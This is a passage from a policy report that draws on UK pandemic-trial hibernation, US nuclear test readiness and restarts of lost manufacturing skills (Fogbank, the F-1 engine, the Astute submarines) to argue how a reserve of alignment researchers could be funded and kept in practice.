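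The investigators announced the result in June 2020. Of the 2,104 patients who received dexamethasone, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received usual care. The benefit was greatest for patients on ventilators, of whom 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it. Among patients who needed oxygen but no ventilator, deaths fell from 26.2% to 23.3%. Patients who needed neither did not benefit. Somewhat more of them died with the drug, though that difference could be due to chance.

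In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Heather Hallett calls dexamethasone arguably the most important treatment of the pandemic and cites an estimate that it had saved 22,000 lives in Britain by March 2021. Gale and colleagues give the same estimate and a second one of 12,000 lives saved over six months.

It is hard to tell how much ASAP contributed to this success. Professor Nicholas White, who gave expert evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), said the benefit of steroids "was a surprise". Observational studies from the 2009 pandemic had linked steroids to higher mortality. A team that had spent years preparing to test a steroid may have helped get one into RECOVERY from the first weeks, when doctors and companies were more excited about antiviral drugs.

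The preparations themselves mattered less. The ASAP team had rejected randomisation by website because it thought busy doctors would find it too slow. RECOVERY used a website and recruited faster than ASAP had planned to. The carton problem that the Derby drill uncovered was therefore irrelevant in 2020. ASAP mainly contributed the research question, the dose and some of the people.

ASAP might also have missed the benefit if it had run alone. With 2,200 patients split evenly, it would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the overall difference in deaths that RECOVERY found. Its main measure combined deaths with admissions to intensive care, which could have improved its chance of detecting a benefit, but much of RECOVERY's value came from its size.

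### Whether hibernation made the difference

Simpson and colleagues call their model "an optimal way" to prepare for pandemics. They were judging their own work only weeks into the pandemic, before most of the studies had produced results. They all declared grants from NIHR, and Steve Goodacre, who led PAINTED, had chaired NIHR's board for the pandemic influenza call.

They also had no comparison group. Their implicit comparison is with 2009, but other things had changed by 2020. Chapter 3, on research, of the official *Technical Report on the COVID-19 Pandemic in the UK* (2022) describes how regulators completed ethical and scientific reviews in days instead of months. This speed reduced the advantage of having approvals ready and let researchers launch many new studies within weeks.

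The same chapter partly supports hibernation. Senior medical and scientific advisers who had helped to lead the response wrote it, and they say that "sleeping protocols" helped research to start rapidly. Their example is an ISARIC study, which built on a network from the 2009 pandemic and was not one of the original eight. They give most of the credit to strengths that Britain already had, including its scientists, a health service used to running trials, coordinated funding and willing volunteers. Gale and colleagues similarly credit decades of investment in research, although they were evaluating their own organisation and relied mostly on researchers' self-reports.

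The Inquiry is more independent and also favoured hibernated studies, but it based this conclusion on testimony and the general case for starting early. No published evaluation appears to compare how long hibernated and new studies took to recruit their first patients in 2020. Someone could still make that comparison from trial records, and it would be worth doing before anyone copies the model elsewhere.

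On current evidence, hibernation probably saved weeks for the narrower studies, such as the surveillance of pregnant women, and helped RECOVERY less. A few weeks are valuable in a pandemic, and the programme cost so little that even a modest time saving would justify it.

The British experience is weaker evidence about what happens when a whole field disperses, because the people who ran the dormant studies held posts in universities and hospitals and did related research throughout the eight years. Nobody had to find or retrain them when the studies were activated. A hibernated alignment study whose designers had all left for other jobs would be more like the serology tests, with a complete protocol but too few people able to carry it out.

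FLU-CATs suggests a better arrangement for alignment. A small team could run its audit on each major open-weight model, much as the doctors ran theirs each winter. The team would stay in practice and notice when its tools no longer suited current models. The results would be useful even if no emergency came.

### What Britain did with the model afterwards

British funders did not give RECOVERY permanent support. In July 2022, the BMJ's *Covid-19* (2022) reported that RECOVERY's funding would end that October, and that NIHR and UK Research and Innovation, the MRC's parent body, had rejected its proposal to test influenza drugs. The funders wanted researchers to compete openly for an influenza trial. That November, *First adaptive clinical trial for flu* (Eckford, 2022) reported the launch of a £2.9 million trial for severe influenza under REMAP-CAP, another large trial that had tested COVID-19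 treatments. The government therefore kept some of the capacity, but through a different team.

RECOVERY's public funding ran until March 2024, according to the health minister Caulfield (2024), in *Disease Control*. The trial then continued in Britain with money from Flu Lab, an American philanthropic organisation. East Devon Watch's *Dismay as UK government halts cash for world-renowned Covid programme* (2024) reports that Martin Landray, one of the trial's two leaders, complained that other countries were preparing to spend heavily on similar schemes while Britain was losing interest. Flu Lab pays RECOVERY to test influenza treatments including low-dose corticosteroids, according to the University of Oxford. RECOVERY is therefore studying ASAP's original question, whether steroids help patients with influenza, more than a decade after NIHR first paid for a trial of it.

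Officials still wanted the trials to recruit. In January 2024, Chappell (2024), the health department's chief scientific adviser, asked hospitals to make every effort to enrol influenza patients in REMAP-CAP or RECOVERY. But the government had already cut other pandemic projects, including React-1, a large infection survey run by Imperial College London. It ended React-1's funding while cases were rising again (Research Professional News, *Researchers disappointed as government ceases funding for Imperial's React-1 study*).

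In July 2024 the Inquiry recommended a larger and better-funded programme, with either hibernated studies or existing ones that researchers could adapt quickly. The UK government replied in January 2025 that it was mainly commissioning studies that do research between pandemics and can switch to a new disease, along with some hibernated protocols. It had also agreed a framework for dividing the work among its research funders. This approach puts more weight on keeping researchers busy and less on preparing documents, which fits the experience of 2020. It does not solve the problem RECOVERY had in 2022, when a working team had to compete for funding to stay together.

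### Two lines of work on coronavirus vaccines

Vaccine research provides a contrast between shelving a finished product and continuing to study the underlying problem. SARS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people in 2002–04 and then disappeared. Peter Hotez, Maria Elena Bottazzi and their colleagues in Houston spent years developing a vaccine against it and had a batch made in 2016. By then few funders were interested in SARS, and the batch stayed in storage because the team could not raise the money to test the vaccine in people. Hotez said in March 2020 that with earlier investment, his team could have been ready to test the vaccine when the new outbreak began in China.

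Nobody knows whether the stored vaccine batch would have worked against the new virus, which is related to the SARS virus but not the same. The team's methods proved more useful. Hotez and Bottazzi used them to develop Corbevax, a COVID-19 vaccine that India authorised in December 2021, a year after Britain gave its first COVID-19 vaccinations.

Other researchers kept working on the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and a vaccine works better if it presents the earlier shape to the immune system. Barney Graham at the US National Institutes of Health, Jason McLellan and their collaborators studied the spike of the coronavirus that causes MERS, a disease that appeared in 2012. In 2017 they published a way to hold the spike in its earlier shape by changing two of its building blocks. When Chinese scientists released the new virus's genetic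 sequence in January 2020, the researchers could make the same change within days. The Moderna, Pfizer-BioNTech, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax vaccines all used this change. The Oxford vaccine did not, but Gale and colleagues trace that vaccine to years of earlier MRC-funded research as well.

The comparison makes continued research look somewhat better than it is, because people remember the lines of work that succeeded. According to the technical report's research chapter, the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines surprised almost all scientists, while decades of serious investment have produced no vaccine against HIV. The Houston team also lacked money for trials, which is a different problem from letting a skill lapse.

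Even so, the spike researchers offered something a stored vaccine could not. They understood the problem well enough to apply their solution to a virus they had never seen, and they were still at work when it appeared. A funder of alignment research who can't afford both should probably support a few people who study how models hide their aims rather than store a finished test designed for today's models.

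## Thirty years of readiness for a nuclear test that did not take place

Britain's influenza studies spent eight years on standby for a pandemic. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and for most of that time it has been under orders to stay ready for a test. In November 1993 President Clinton directed the Department of Energy, which runs the country's weapons laboratories, to remain able to carry out a test within two to three years. Because no test has followed, nobody knows whether the department could meet that deadline. The evidence on its readiness comes from audits, the department's own reports to Congress and the opinions of people who ran the old tests.

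### An earlier pause and the plan that followed

Officials wanted a deadline because a previous pause had ended badly. The United States stopped testing in late 1958. In 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing and carried out 57 tests in three months. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves, 2020), a study by an Air Force fellow at Los Alamos National Laboratory, quotes Robert Osborne, an engineer there, who recalled that within six months of the pause the staff "had dispersed to such a point" that they could no longer perform a comprehensive test. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that a research team can quickly lose its collective ability even if its employer stays open.

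After 1992 the Department of Energy kept people busy on related work instead of paying a separate team to wait. Most of that work belongs to the Stockpile Stewardship Program, whose scientists use experiments, inspections and computer simulations to check that ageing weapons still function. *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011), the department's report to Congress, says the department let capabilities lapse if it expected to be able to rebuild them before the deadline. It had to maintain separately only the capabilities that no other programme used and that it could not rebuild in time.

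A funder of alignment research could sort skills the same way and pay to maintain only those that ordinary machine-learning jobs do not exercise. The method's weakness is that it relies on a guess that a lost skill could be rebuilt in time, and nobody learns whether the guess was right until the countdown to the deadline has begun.

### Archives, mentors, retirees and exercises

The largest archive is at Los Alamos. It holds more than 10 million documents from 75 years of weapons work, including films, drawings and scientists' notes, which archivists are digitising and cataloguing. Steeves also wants someone to interview the remaining testers, which suggests that the files do not contain everything the testers know. The weapons complex had already found that its records were incomplete when it had to remake a lost material called Fogbank.

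A mentor programme let experienced testers teach scientists too young to have taken part in a test. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Test Readiness Program* (2002), an audit of the Nevada test site and its contractors, found that the mentor programme could not attract enough participants for the vacancies. Many retirees who had volunteered as mentors or stand-ins had done nothing for the readiness programme since retiring. By 2011 the department had no funded programme to train replacements for the key posts.

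The department set up a formal corps of retirees in 1997. In 2011 it had about 74 members, who could teach, advise current staff and help with archives. At least a fifth of its present and former members had done some of this work, so the corps was more active than the Army's Individual Ready Reserve. But the auditors had found in 2002 that its records did not show what the retirees were qualified to do, or whether they could still do it.

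The department's 2011 report lists three limits on the corps. Members were aging, and fewer were available each year. They also had trouble switching from the technologies they had used to current ones, and they did not know the current safety requirements. Former alignment researchers would face the last two problems long before they grew old.

The first problem has grown much worse. In 2002 the experienced staff in Nevada had an average age of nearly 53, and almost half could retire within five years. Their average age would now be about 77.

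An order at the Nevada site also required exercises, both of single functions and of the whole operation, and an annual report on the findings. Actual training fell short of this. The 2002 audit found that many people in key posts had received no test-related training since the mid-1990s. Several who had trained told the auditors that the training was not an adequate substitute for real tests. An audit in 1999 had found the main contractor's training satisfactory, but that programme counted classes and reading as well as experiments, and only the experiments would pass the four-part test.

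Instead of exercising every part of a test, the contractor ran a computer model of one to show that it could meet the deadline. The model simulated how people worked in 1992, when someone might have spent 48 hours straight on a task. Newer safety rules forbade that, so the same task would now take longer or need more staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for weapons, told the auditors that the model was not a critical capability and did not replace any real activity. The auditors replied that the contractor had been using it as evidence of readiness. Alignment reservists who practised only on an old stored AI model could likewise overestimate their readiness.

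### Experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion

Subcritical experiments are much closer to a full nuclear test. Staff carry them out underground in Nevada, using plutonium and conventional explosives but causing no nuclear explosion. Like a full test, they require very fast measurements and large teams from several organisations. They are mainly meant to collect data about the stockpile, and the department describes the benefit to test readiness as secondary. They have probably lasted because somebody needs the data every year, whether or not anyone is thinking about readiness.

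Subcritical experiments have also become less frequent. The department had carried out 26 by its May 2011 report, or nearly two a year since the first in 1997. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) gives a total of 34 by May 2024, so there were only eight in the intervening 13 years, or about one every 20 months. Staff do other experiments in between, but a scientist who joined in 2011 and stayed for five years might have seen only three of the experiments that most resemble a test. NNSA officials said in 2023 that they would increase the number to three a year by the end of the decade.

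An experiment in July 2006 also served as a rehearsal. The team arranged it more like a full test than any earlier subcritical experiment, and according to the Department of Energy, "many issues came to light". The Derby drill and the unannounced activation of the cargo ships also exposed hidden faults.

### The budget that disappeared

The 2006 experiment was part of a recovery in readiness that depended on extra funding. In 2002 the Nevada office estimated that $10 million a year would leave the readiness deadline "at risk" and that an extra $5 million would secure it. From 2003 NNSA used funds from Congress to update test plans and safety analyses, restore instruments and refresh their operators' skills. By fiscal year 2006, the department says, it had regained a solid ability to test within 24 months.

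Congress wanted a shorter lead time, and from October 2006 *50 USC 2528a* required the department to be able to resume testing within 18 months. An official report described by the Arms Control Association warned that a posture of six or 12 months would mean a "substantial diversion of personnel and facilities at the laboratories". By 2011 the department was again assessing its readiness against the old range of 24 to 36 months.

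Spending on readiness peaked in fiscal year 2006 and then fell. Since fiscal year 2010, readiness has had no separate budget line, and other programmes have paid for the parts of it they needed for their own work. The department reported that it had ended many activities whose only purpose was readiness.

The 2011 report shows the effect on staffing. Of the 411 key and critical posts required for a test, 59 were empty. The main contractor had filled 155 of its own posts with 128 people, reasoning that one veteran could cover several jobs if the schedule allowed. Its project manager's post was vacant. These figures were partly out of date. The last formal review of the posts was in 2006, the figures for Los Alamos dated from 2003, and staff lacked the money to keep the databases current. The department also acknowledged that it had no way to fully evaluate replacements after training them.

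The sums were tiny compared with the rest of the weapons programme. Even after inflation, the $15 million a year that would have secured the deadline in 2002 is less than 1% of the $4.2 billion NNSA requested in fiscal year 2026 for the research programme that now supports much of its test readiness. The small amount did not protect the funding from cuts, probably because cutting it had no visible effect the following year.

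NNSA still plans less thoroughly for staff than for facilities. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), published in July, examines an internal plan from 2024 for the agency's science and engineering over the next 20 years. NNSA identified and ranked 46 investments in facilities. It also collected estimates of the staff, equipment and materials it would need, but did not fully assess them and had no plans to. Officials said they had concentrated on facilities because of a deadline for another planning document. GAO recommended that NNSA analyse its workforce needs, and the agency has outlined how it will respond. The plan covers all of NNSA's research, not test readiness in particular, but the agency will struggle to notice when a rare skill is about to disappear if it has not worked out how many people it needs.

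### Three years or ten

Official estimates of the time needed for a test differ mainly because they describe different tests:

| Source of the estimate | Type of test | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton's directive, 1993 | Not specified | 2 to 3 years |
| Task force including the three laboratory directors, 2010 | A very simple test for political purposes | 6 to 10 months |
| The same task force | A fully instrumented test of a problem in the stockpile | 24 to 36 months |
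| The same task force | Tests to develop a new capability | Up to 60 months |
| Biden administration memorandum, 2022 | An existing weapon, with limited measurements | Within 36 months |
| Two former testing experts, reported by Steeves in 2020 | A return to testing | 5 to 10 years |

The three-year promise has survived partly because the task has become smaller. The 2010 task force assumed that the President would declare an emergency, waive the relevant laws and provide extra money. According to the department's 2011 report, its estimates of readiness had held steady or improved since 2009, "not due to any actual improvement" in equipment or preparation, but because analysts now assumed the waivers. The 2022 memorandum also assumes that the government will overcome legal barriers, and it calls for a simpler test than the department used to plan for.

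When testing was routine, the department normally needed about 18 months to prepare a test. Its range of 24 to 36 months therefore implies that decades of inactivity would add only six to 18 months. The two experts' range implies that they would add three and a half to eight and a half years.

Steeves gives several reasons to take the longer estimate seriously. At the peak, about 4,000 people at Los Alamos and 7,000 in Nevada worked on tests, and few people with hands-on experience remain. Much of the specialised equipment has deteriorated, and some of it is no longer manufactured. NNSA divides a test into at least fourteen functions, from security and transport to measurement and chemistry. Separate groups can maintain many of these functions in their daily work, but a test requires all of them to work together. A scientist at Sandia National Laboratories compares this to an athlete who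 exercises 20% of his skills and expects to perform at 100% on game day.

But the estimate is only two people's opinion, and Steeves notes that nobody in the weapons complex had formally tried to produce a better one. People who spent their careers on a craft may overestimate how hard it is to relearn. The department's figure is biased the other way, since the department is reporting on its own compliance with an order. A simple test may well take about as long as the department says, while a sustained programme of the old kind would take much longer. In 2011 the department lacked the ability to resume such a programme and had no plan to acquire it.

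A 2012 National Academies study gave a different explanation for the delay. According to the Congressional Research Service, it found that compliance with environmental, health and safety rules affects the response time more than technical requirements or the need to restore equipment. According to the 2002 audit, for example, a single safety review covering all the necessary areas would have taken 28 months, longer than the lower end of the official range.

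A president could waive the rules in an emergency. That would save time, but the hazards would remain, and staff would have to rely more on their own judgement about work that hardly any of them had done before. Similarly, in an emergency investigation of an AI model, a developer might skip its usual access checks to let outside researchers in quickly, but inexperienced researchers would then be more likely to leak the model or damage evidence.

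Some people doubt that the old skills matter much. Since 1996 the directors of the weapons laboratories have reported every year that they did not need a test to certify the stockpile. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Senate committee in May 2026 that they had certified it again, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Joseph Martz, a senior scientist at Los Alamos, told Steeves that testing had been "the world's biggest shortcut", because it let scientists assess a weapon without understanding every detail. Without tests, they had to study the physics more closely.

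The directors' letters are good evidence that the laboratories can do without tests, but not that they could carry one out. This gives an alignment funder a reason to protect the ability to answer a question, such as whether a model is hiding its aims, before protecting any particular method. If researchers find a better method, the older one can safely lapse.

### A programme to exercise design skills

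Weapons designers also had too little practice. Scheber and Harvey (2015), in *Assessment of U.S. Readiness to Design, Develop and Produce Nuclear Warheads*, reviewed two decades of studies and found that they consistently reported that the laboratories were not exercising important design skills. Most of the work was refurbishing existing weapons, which uses only some of those skills. They also argue that designers had come to depend too much on simulation. One designer says that "the codes always lie", and without enough experiments a newcomer may not learn where and why they go wrong. Scheber and Harvey wrote for a think tank that advocates a stronger nuclear force, but their sources include the National Research Council and a bipartisan commission.

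In the same year, Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program. Its statute requires the government to continually exercise the skills needed at every stage of a weapon's life, from first concept to production, and to pass on "direct experience" from one generation of designers and engineers to the next. This is stricter than requiring it to keep records or hold classes. Early-career staff in the programme work on difficult problems under experienced mentors.

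The arrangement has a clear advantage over the earlier mentor scheme, because the younger person has a piece of work to finish and the mentor has something to correct. The feedback is less complete than what testers once received, because nobody will ever detonate the result. The programme also covers far more than testing. Steeves thought it could help with test readiness if it gave the subject enough attention, and Michael Bernardin, who then ran weapons physics at Los Alamos, said it could "provide the opportunity to grow the needed expertise". No public study appears to compare the judgement of scientists who went through the programme with that of colleagues who did not.

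### After the President's call for tests

In late October 2025 President Trump called for nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. This looked like the order to test that the department had been preparing for since 1993, but it was unclear what he wanted. In December the Congressional Research Service could not tell what policy change, if any, would follow.

Officials did little to settle the question over the next year. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the country would return to testing but not to huge atmospheric explosions, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026). In March his superior, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that "we're still assessing" and that there was no decision yet on what a testing programme would look like, as Defense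 Daily's *State Department Arms Control Chief* reports. He did not rule out underground tests, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mediafax's *SUA evaluează reluarea testelor nucleare. Ce spune oficialul Departamentului de Stat*. In his May testimony Wright said that he saw no technical need for a test but that the President might have other reasons.

No nuclear test appears to have taken place by early October 2026. On 30 September, NNSA (2026) announced an underground experiment in Nevada with chemical explosives. KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts* says the experiment was meant to improve detection of nuclear tests, including explosions that another country has tried to muffle. The experiment may have given some staff useful practice underground, but it was not a readiness exercise.

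The confusion matters because the purpose of a test can change the preparation time from months to years, according to the task force's estimates. Staff cannot prepare well for an unspecified task. A call-up of alignment researchers could similarly stall if a funder or government announced an emergency without saying what it wanted to know. The retainer contract should describe a few likely tasks in advance, such as auditing one model for hidden aims or checking a developer's explanation of an incident, and state how long each would take to start.

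The President's call also revived the argument about money. In October 2025, Scheber (2025) recommended surveying what remains, restoring the ability to carry out a fully instrumented test within two years, and putting readiness funds in an "escrow" account that officials would draw on when preparations began. An escrow account would speed up activation, but it would not pay anyone to practise during the wait. A reserve needs money for both, and the money for practice disappeared after 2006.

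### Skills that stayed in use and skills that survive on paper

Scientists at the laboratories and in Nevada still practise fast measurement, computer simulation, underground work and the safe handling of dangerous materials. Current projects need all these skills, and new staff learn them from colleagues who have used them recently. The laboratories are now much better at some of them than they were in 1992.

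Skill in containment, which means keeping radioactive material underground after an explosion, has declined the most. Subcritical experiments give no practice in it, because they produce no nuclear explosion to contain. Steeves quotes Wendee Brunish, who had led the containment group at Los Alamos, warning that the expertise to design and judge containment "will soon be almost non-existent". Knowledge of how to direct a complete test also survives mainly in plans, archives and the memories of a few retirees. The 2006 experiment rehearsed parts of that work, but anyone who took part at 30 is now 50.

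The weapons laboratories have still kept more expertise than any reserve corps described so far. Contractors employ about 59,000 people across the eight sites of the weapons complex. The government needs their main work every year, so the contractors can recruit, train and promote people without waiting for an emergency. That work also competes for staff with test readiness. NNSA is running five weapon modernisation programmes at once, and its officials call this their busiest period in three decades. Government AI institutes are the nearest equivalent for alignment, though they are far younger and smaller.

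Alignment researchers can rehearse a whole investigation without breaking any treaty. This gives them a large advantage over nuclear testers, who cannot rehearse a complete test without carrying one out. The reserve's yearly exercise should therefore include getting access to the model, dividing the work, disagreeing about the evidence and delivering a conclusion by a deadline, as well as finding the planted flaw.

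## Attempts to restart work from records and surviving hardware

The weapons laboratories kept some of their skills by using them every year. Other engineers have had to restart work from the documents, equipment and spare parts their predecessors left. Three cases suggest how useful such materials are.

Fogbank is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. NNSA needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost everyone with expertise in making it had retired or left. The production buildings were gone too, apart from a pilot plant for small test quantities.

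The F-1 engine lifted the Saturn V moon rockets between 1967 and 1973, according to SpaceNews. In 2012 and 2013, young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center studied it as a possible model for a new engine. They took apart and fired its gas generator, which drives the pump that feeds fuel to the engine.

The Astute is a British nuclear-powered attack submarine. According to RAND's 2011 study of the programme, almost 20 years had passed since British engineers designed the previous class, the Vanguard. The gap in building was shorter, because the shipyard at Barrow launched its last Vanguard boat in 1998, a year after the government signed the Astute contract.

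| Restart | Gap | What survived | What was missing | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Up to ten years before planning began in 2000 | A pilot plant and a few records | The makers, the factory and most process records | Usable material in 2008; $69 million over plan |
| F-1 gas generator | 40 years since the last flight | Engines, drawings and test data | Experience with kerosene engines, and some blueprints | Fired in January 2013; no published cost |
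| Astute | Almost 20 years since the last design | A shipyard, older designs and some experienced staff | Many designers, builders and suppliers | First boat 57 months late; £1.35 billion (53%) over the contract price |

### What the records left out

The old submarine drawings at Barrow contained little detail, so craftsmen relied on years of experience to decide how to build what they showed. This worked while the craftsmen stayed, but employment at the yard fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Sociologists call this unwritten know-how tacit knowledge, and argue that it passes mainly between people who work together.

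New design software eventually produced more detailed drawings with instructions for each step of the build, but RAND found that they conflicted with how the remaining workers were used to working. This caused more confusion and delay until the workers learned to follow the drawings and the designers adapted them.

Fogbank's original makers may never have had some of the knowledge that was later missing. Los Alamos described the recovery in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". In a retelling by Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, an impurity turned out to matter, which the original makers had not known. If so, even their complete instructions would have left this out.

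Surviving hardware can supply information that nobody thought to record. 3D Systems' *NASA achieves precise 3D reconstruction of the Apollo F‑1 engine* reports that the engine's blueprints were incomplete and that NASA worried about correctly reassembling the more than 400 major parts. The company sells scanning technology, so it had an interest in stressing the gaps. However large those gaps were, the engineers could measure the actual parts.

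### Suppliers, regulators and managers

Lost skill and poor records were only some of the causes of delay. The Astute's planners expected to take most of its equipment from existing submarines and redesign only four of its 13 major systems, but they ended up replacing or extensively modifying ten. This was partly because many suppliers had left the industry when orders stopped, making much of the old equipment unavailable, and partly because the navy asked for more. The chosen reactor needed a wider hull, and the government added a sixth torpedo tube soon after signing the contract.

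Regulators also expected more than they had during the earlier work. From 1996, civil and military nuclear regulators examined the Barrow site jointly. The builder, BAE Systems, said this greatly increased the cost of showing that its work was safe. With Fogbank, NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied to the new factory. NNSA chose the stricter rules late, and the contractor had to install equipment that could withstand earthquakes.

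Management probably mattered as much as any of these. The Astute's first prime contractor, GEC Marconi, had never designed a submarine. It bought the Barrow yard, whose designers had worked on the Vanguard, but kept its own design team in Farnborough and did not add the Barrow designers to it. The company therefore still employed people with some of the skills the programme lacked. The contract also paid for pipes and cables as workers installed them, so the yard installed them before the design was finished and later had to rip some out.

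The government was slow to notice because it had cut its staff at the yard from 50 to four. RAND concludes that the government was losing the ability to be an "intelligent customer". In NASA's *World’s Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion*, a manager similarly explains that hands-on work with the F-1 helps to make staff "smart buyers" of what industry sells. For the same reason, a government that relied on AI companies to audit their own models would need some practised auditors of its own.

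### How much of the delay came from lost knowledge

NNSA planned to open its new Fogbank factory in March 2005 and allowed two years for staff to relearn the process. The factory opened about a year late, which GAO blames on an unrealistic schedule, a dispute over safety rules and a programme manager who had no authority over the construction. NNSA says production succeeded from spring 2008, about two years after the factory opened.

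Relearning therefore took about as long as NNSA had expected, and most of the unplanned delay came from the late building. The two planned years were also a result of having stopped, but the overrun does not include them. Staff might have needed less time if they had practised more in the pilot plant. They used it from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. After funding returned in 2004, they found that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product.

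Lost knowledge accounts for only part of the $69 million overrun. NNSA spent $22 million solving the production problems and $23 million developing a substitute material. It spent the other $24 million keeping Pantex, the plant that assembles the warheads, on standby, which included maintaining the technicians' skills.

The causes of the Astute's overrun are harder to separate. The government measured the overrun against a price lower than its own estimate, and negotiators had cut the allowance for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million. In 2007 the government added £580 million because of inflation and mistaken assumptions about the yard's schedule. RAND still considers the gap in submarine work a big contributor, but does not specify how much of the 53% overrun resulted from lost skill.

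### The case for better archives

All three restarts eventually worked. NASA fired the gas generator, and the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Astute in 2010. NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe for Fogbank. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributed its difficulties to building a complex factory from scratch, though it accepted that retirements had made this harder. It described the new material as "as good as, if not better than" the original. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns for disarmament, argues in *Curating the Stockpile* that the restart had needed only some emphasis.

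On this reading, competent engineers can recover most lost work, and better records would have let them do it sooner. That is partly right, since fuller notes from the 1980s would surely have saved the Fogbank team some time. But NNSA's denial is hard to reconcile with its planning in 2000, when it recognised that it lacked the knowledge and expertise to make the material.

Records also help only if people act on them. NNSA's report on an earlier warhead warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. Yet when NNSA first considered a substitute for Fogbank, it dropped the idea partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. It returned to the substitute in 2007, after Fogbank production had gone wrong.

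The Astute programme recovered with help from people who had stayed in practice. The United States had kept designing submarines after the Cold War, and in 2003 the British government asked the American builder Electric Boat for help. About 100 of its designers and managers joined the work, a dozen of them at Barrow and the rest over a secure data link. They set up the design software, began producing the detailed drawings and taught the yard newer ways of building. One of them later became the project's director. The American help was only part of the reason for the recovery, since the British government also renegotiated the contract and took back much of the oversight it had given up. But an archive could not have replaced that help, which is another reason to keep a small alignment group active, even in another country.

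### Why some restarts go quickly

The F-1 work was the fastest of the three. *Resurrecting the F-1* (Gradl and Black, 2012) presented the scanning of the engine in August 2012, and the gas generator ran for 20 seconds in January 2013. Engineers fired it 11 times during the test series, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket*.

The task was much smaller than the other two. SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013), a reposted NASA report, explains that the team chose the gas generator partly because it was small enough to test in Marshall's own laboratories. The generator produced about 31,000 pounds of force, compared with 1.5 million for the whole engine. Nobody planned to fly it, so it did not have to meet the standards for a working rocket.

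The team also had good material and relevant skills. One of the two gas generators, from the Smithsonian's air and space museum, was in almost perfect condition. The engineers made the new parts they needed by melting metal powder with a laser, so they did not have to find the old suppliers. They had little experience with kerosene, but they were trained in fields such as rocket propulsion and materials science and worked at a centre that tested engines. They also used modern instruments to collect data that the original engineers had not.

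FluTEST, the telephone survey among Britain's hibernated studies, is a better example of restarting quickly from documents alone. Its published questions were enough because polling companies still ran surveys regularly. For the same reason, a machine-learning engineer could probably repeat a well-documented alignment evaluation quickly, though she might have more trouble judging a suspiciously good result.

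### How far the cases apply to alignment

Fogbank and the Astute are well known because they went wrong. Restarts that follow old records and finish on time seldom attract an audit, so these cases cannot show how often restarts fail. GAO was examining how well two departments had managed their programmes, and RAND describes its lessons as managerial. Both studies may therefore give too much weight to management and too little to skills that are harder for an outsider to observe.

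All three cases also concern physical manufacture, whereas much alignment work is software. A researcher can copy a program exactly and try it without first building a factory, which should make restarts in alignment faster and cheaper. But NNSA wanted the same material as before, while returning alignment researchers would have to study new models, so recovering an old method perfectly would only be their first step.

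### Records worth keeping

The cases most strongly support keeping samples of the finished work. The F-1 engineers could measure real parts where the drawings were inadequate. NNSA tried and failed to make a substitute for an old plastic used in the B61 bomb, but recovered the original material from bombs it was dismantling. This was possible only because the military had meanwhile changed its requirements and cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. For alignment, a useful sample would be a complete audit of a model with a planted flaw, including the model, the transcripts and the auditors' wrong guesses.

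Records should also explain why people made their choices. NNSA wanted the new plastic because the old one failed under certain conditions, but it was testing against a 1960s military requirement that the armed forces no longer needed. Officials took two years to tell NNSA this and another two to change the requirement. Trying to develop a substitute added $11 million to the programme's cost. A note explaining the requirement's purpose and when it could lapse might have prompted someone to question it earlier. An alignment team should likewise record which danger each test was meant to detect and which kind of model it was designed for.

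The evidence for recording failed attempts is less direct. The pilot plant's staff had to discover which techniques affected the quality of Fogbank, and they might have learned this from a log of bad batches from the 1980s. Alignment researchers could keep such logs with little effort, because their experiments already run on computers. The failures Leike describes on fuzzy tasks would be good ones to log first.

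None of the three cases shows whether recordings help. A film of a Barrow craftsman at work might have captured steps that the drawings left out, but only if he had explained his decisions as he made them. The equivalent in alignment would be a screen recording of an experienced auditor talking through her doubts. Viewers could not ask follow-up questions, whereas the retired weapons scientists whom the Department of Energy keeps on call can answer them.

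A large archive is not necessarily useful. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1995 that weapons scientists in New Mexico and California were recording their knowledge because they feared the country would otherwise be unable to restart production in 10 or 20 years. The Fogbank restart, at a factory in Tennessee, still suffered from a lack of records. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes the hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks and welding procedures left by Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant in Colorado. The original contract for the Astute submarines contained some 13,000 technical requirements, several of which conflicted, and the government later cut them to about 3,000. For the fourth and later boats, it used the design that had emerged from building the first three.

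The best time to test a record is before its author leaves, while someone can still fill in what it omits. A research group could ask a newcomer to repeat a finished audit on a different model, using only the files, while the original auditor watches and writes down every question the newcomer has to ask. The group could then add the answers to the files.

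## Rerunning old code and reusing archived models in alignment research

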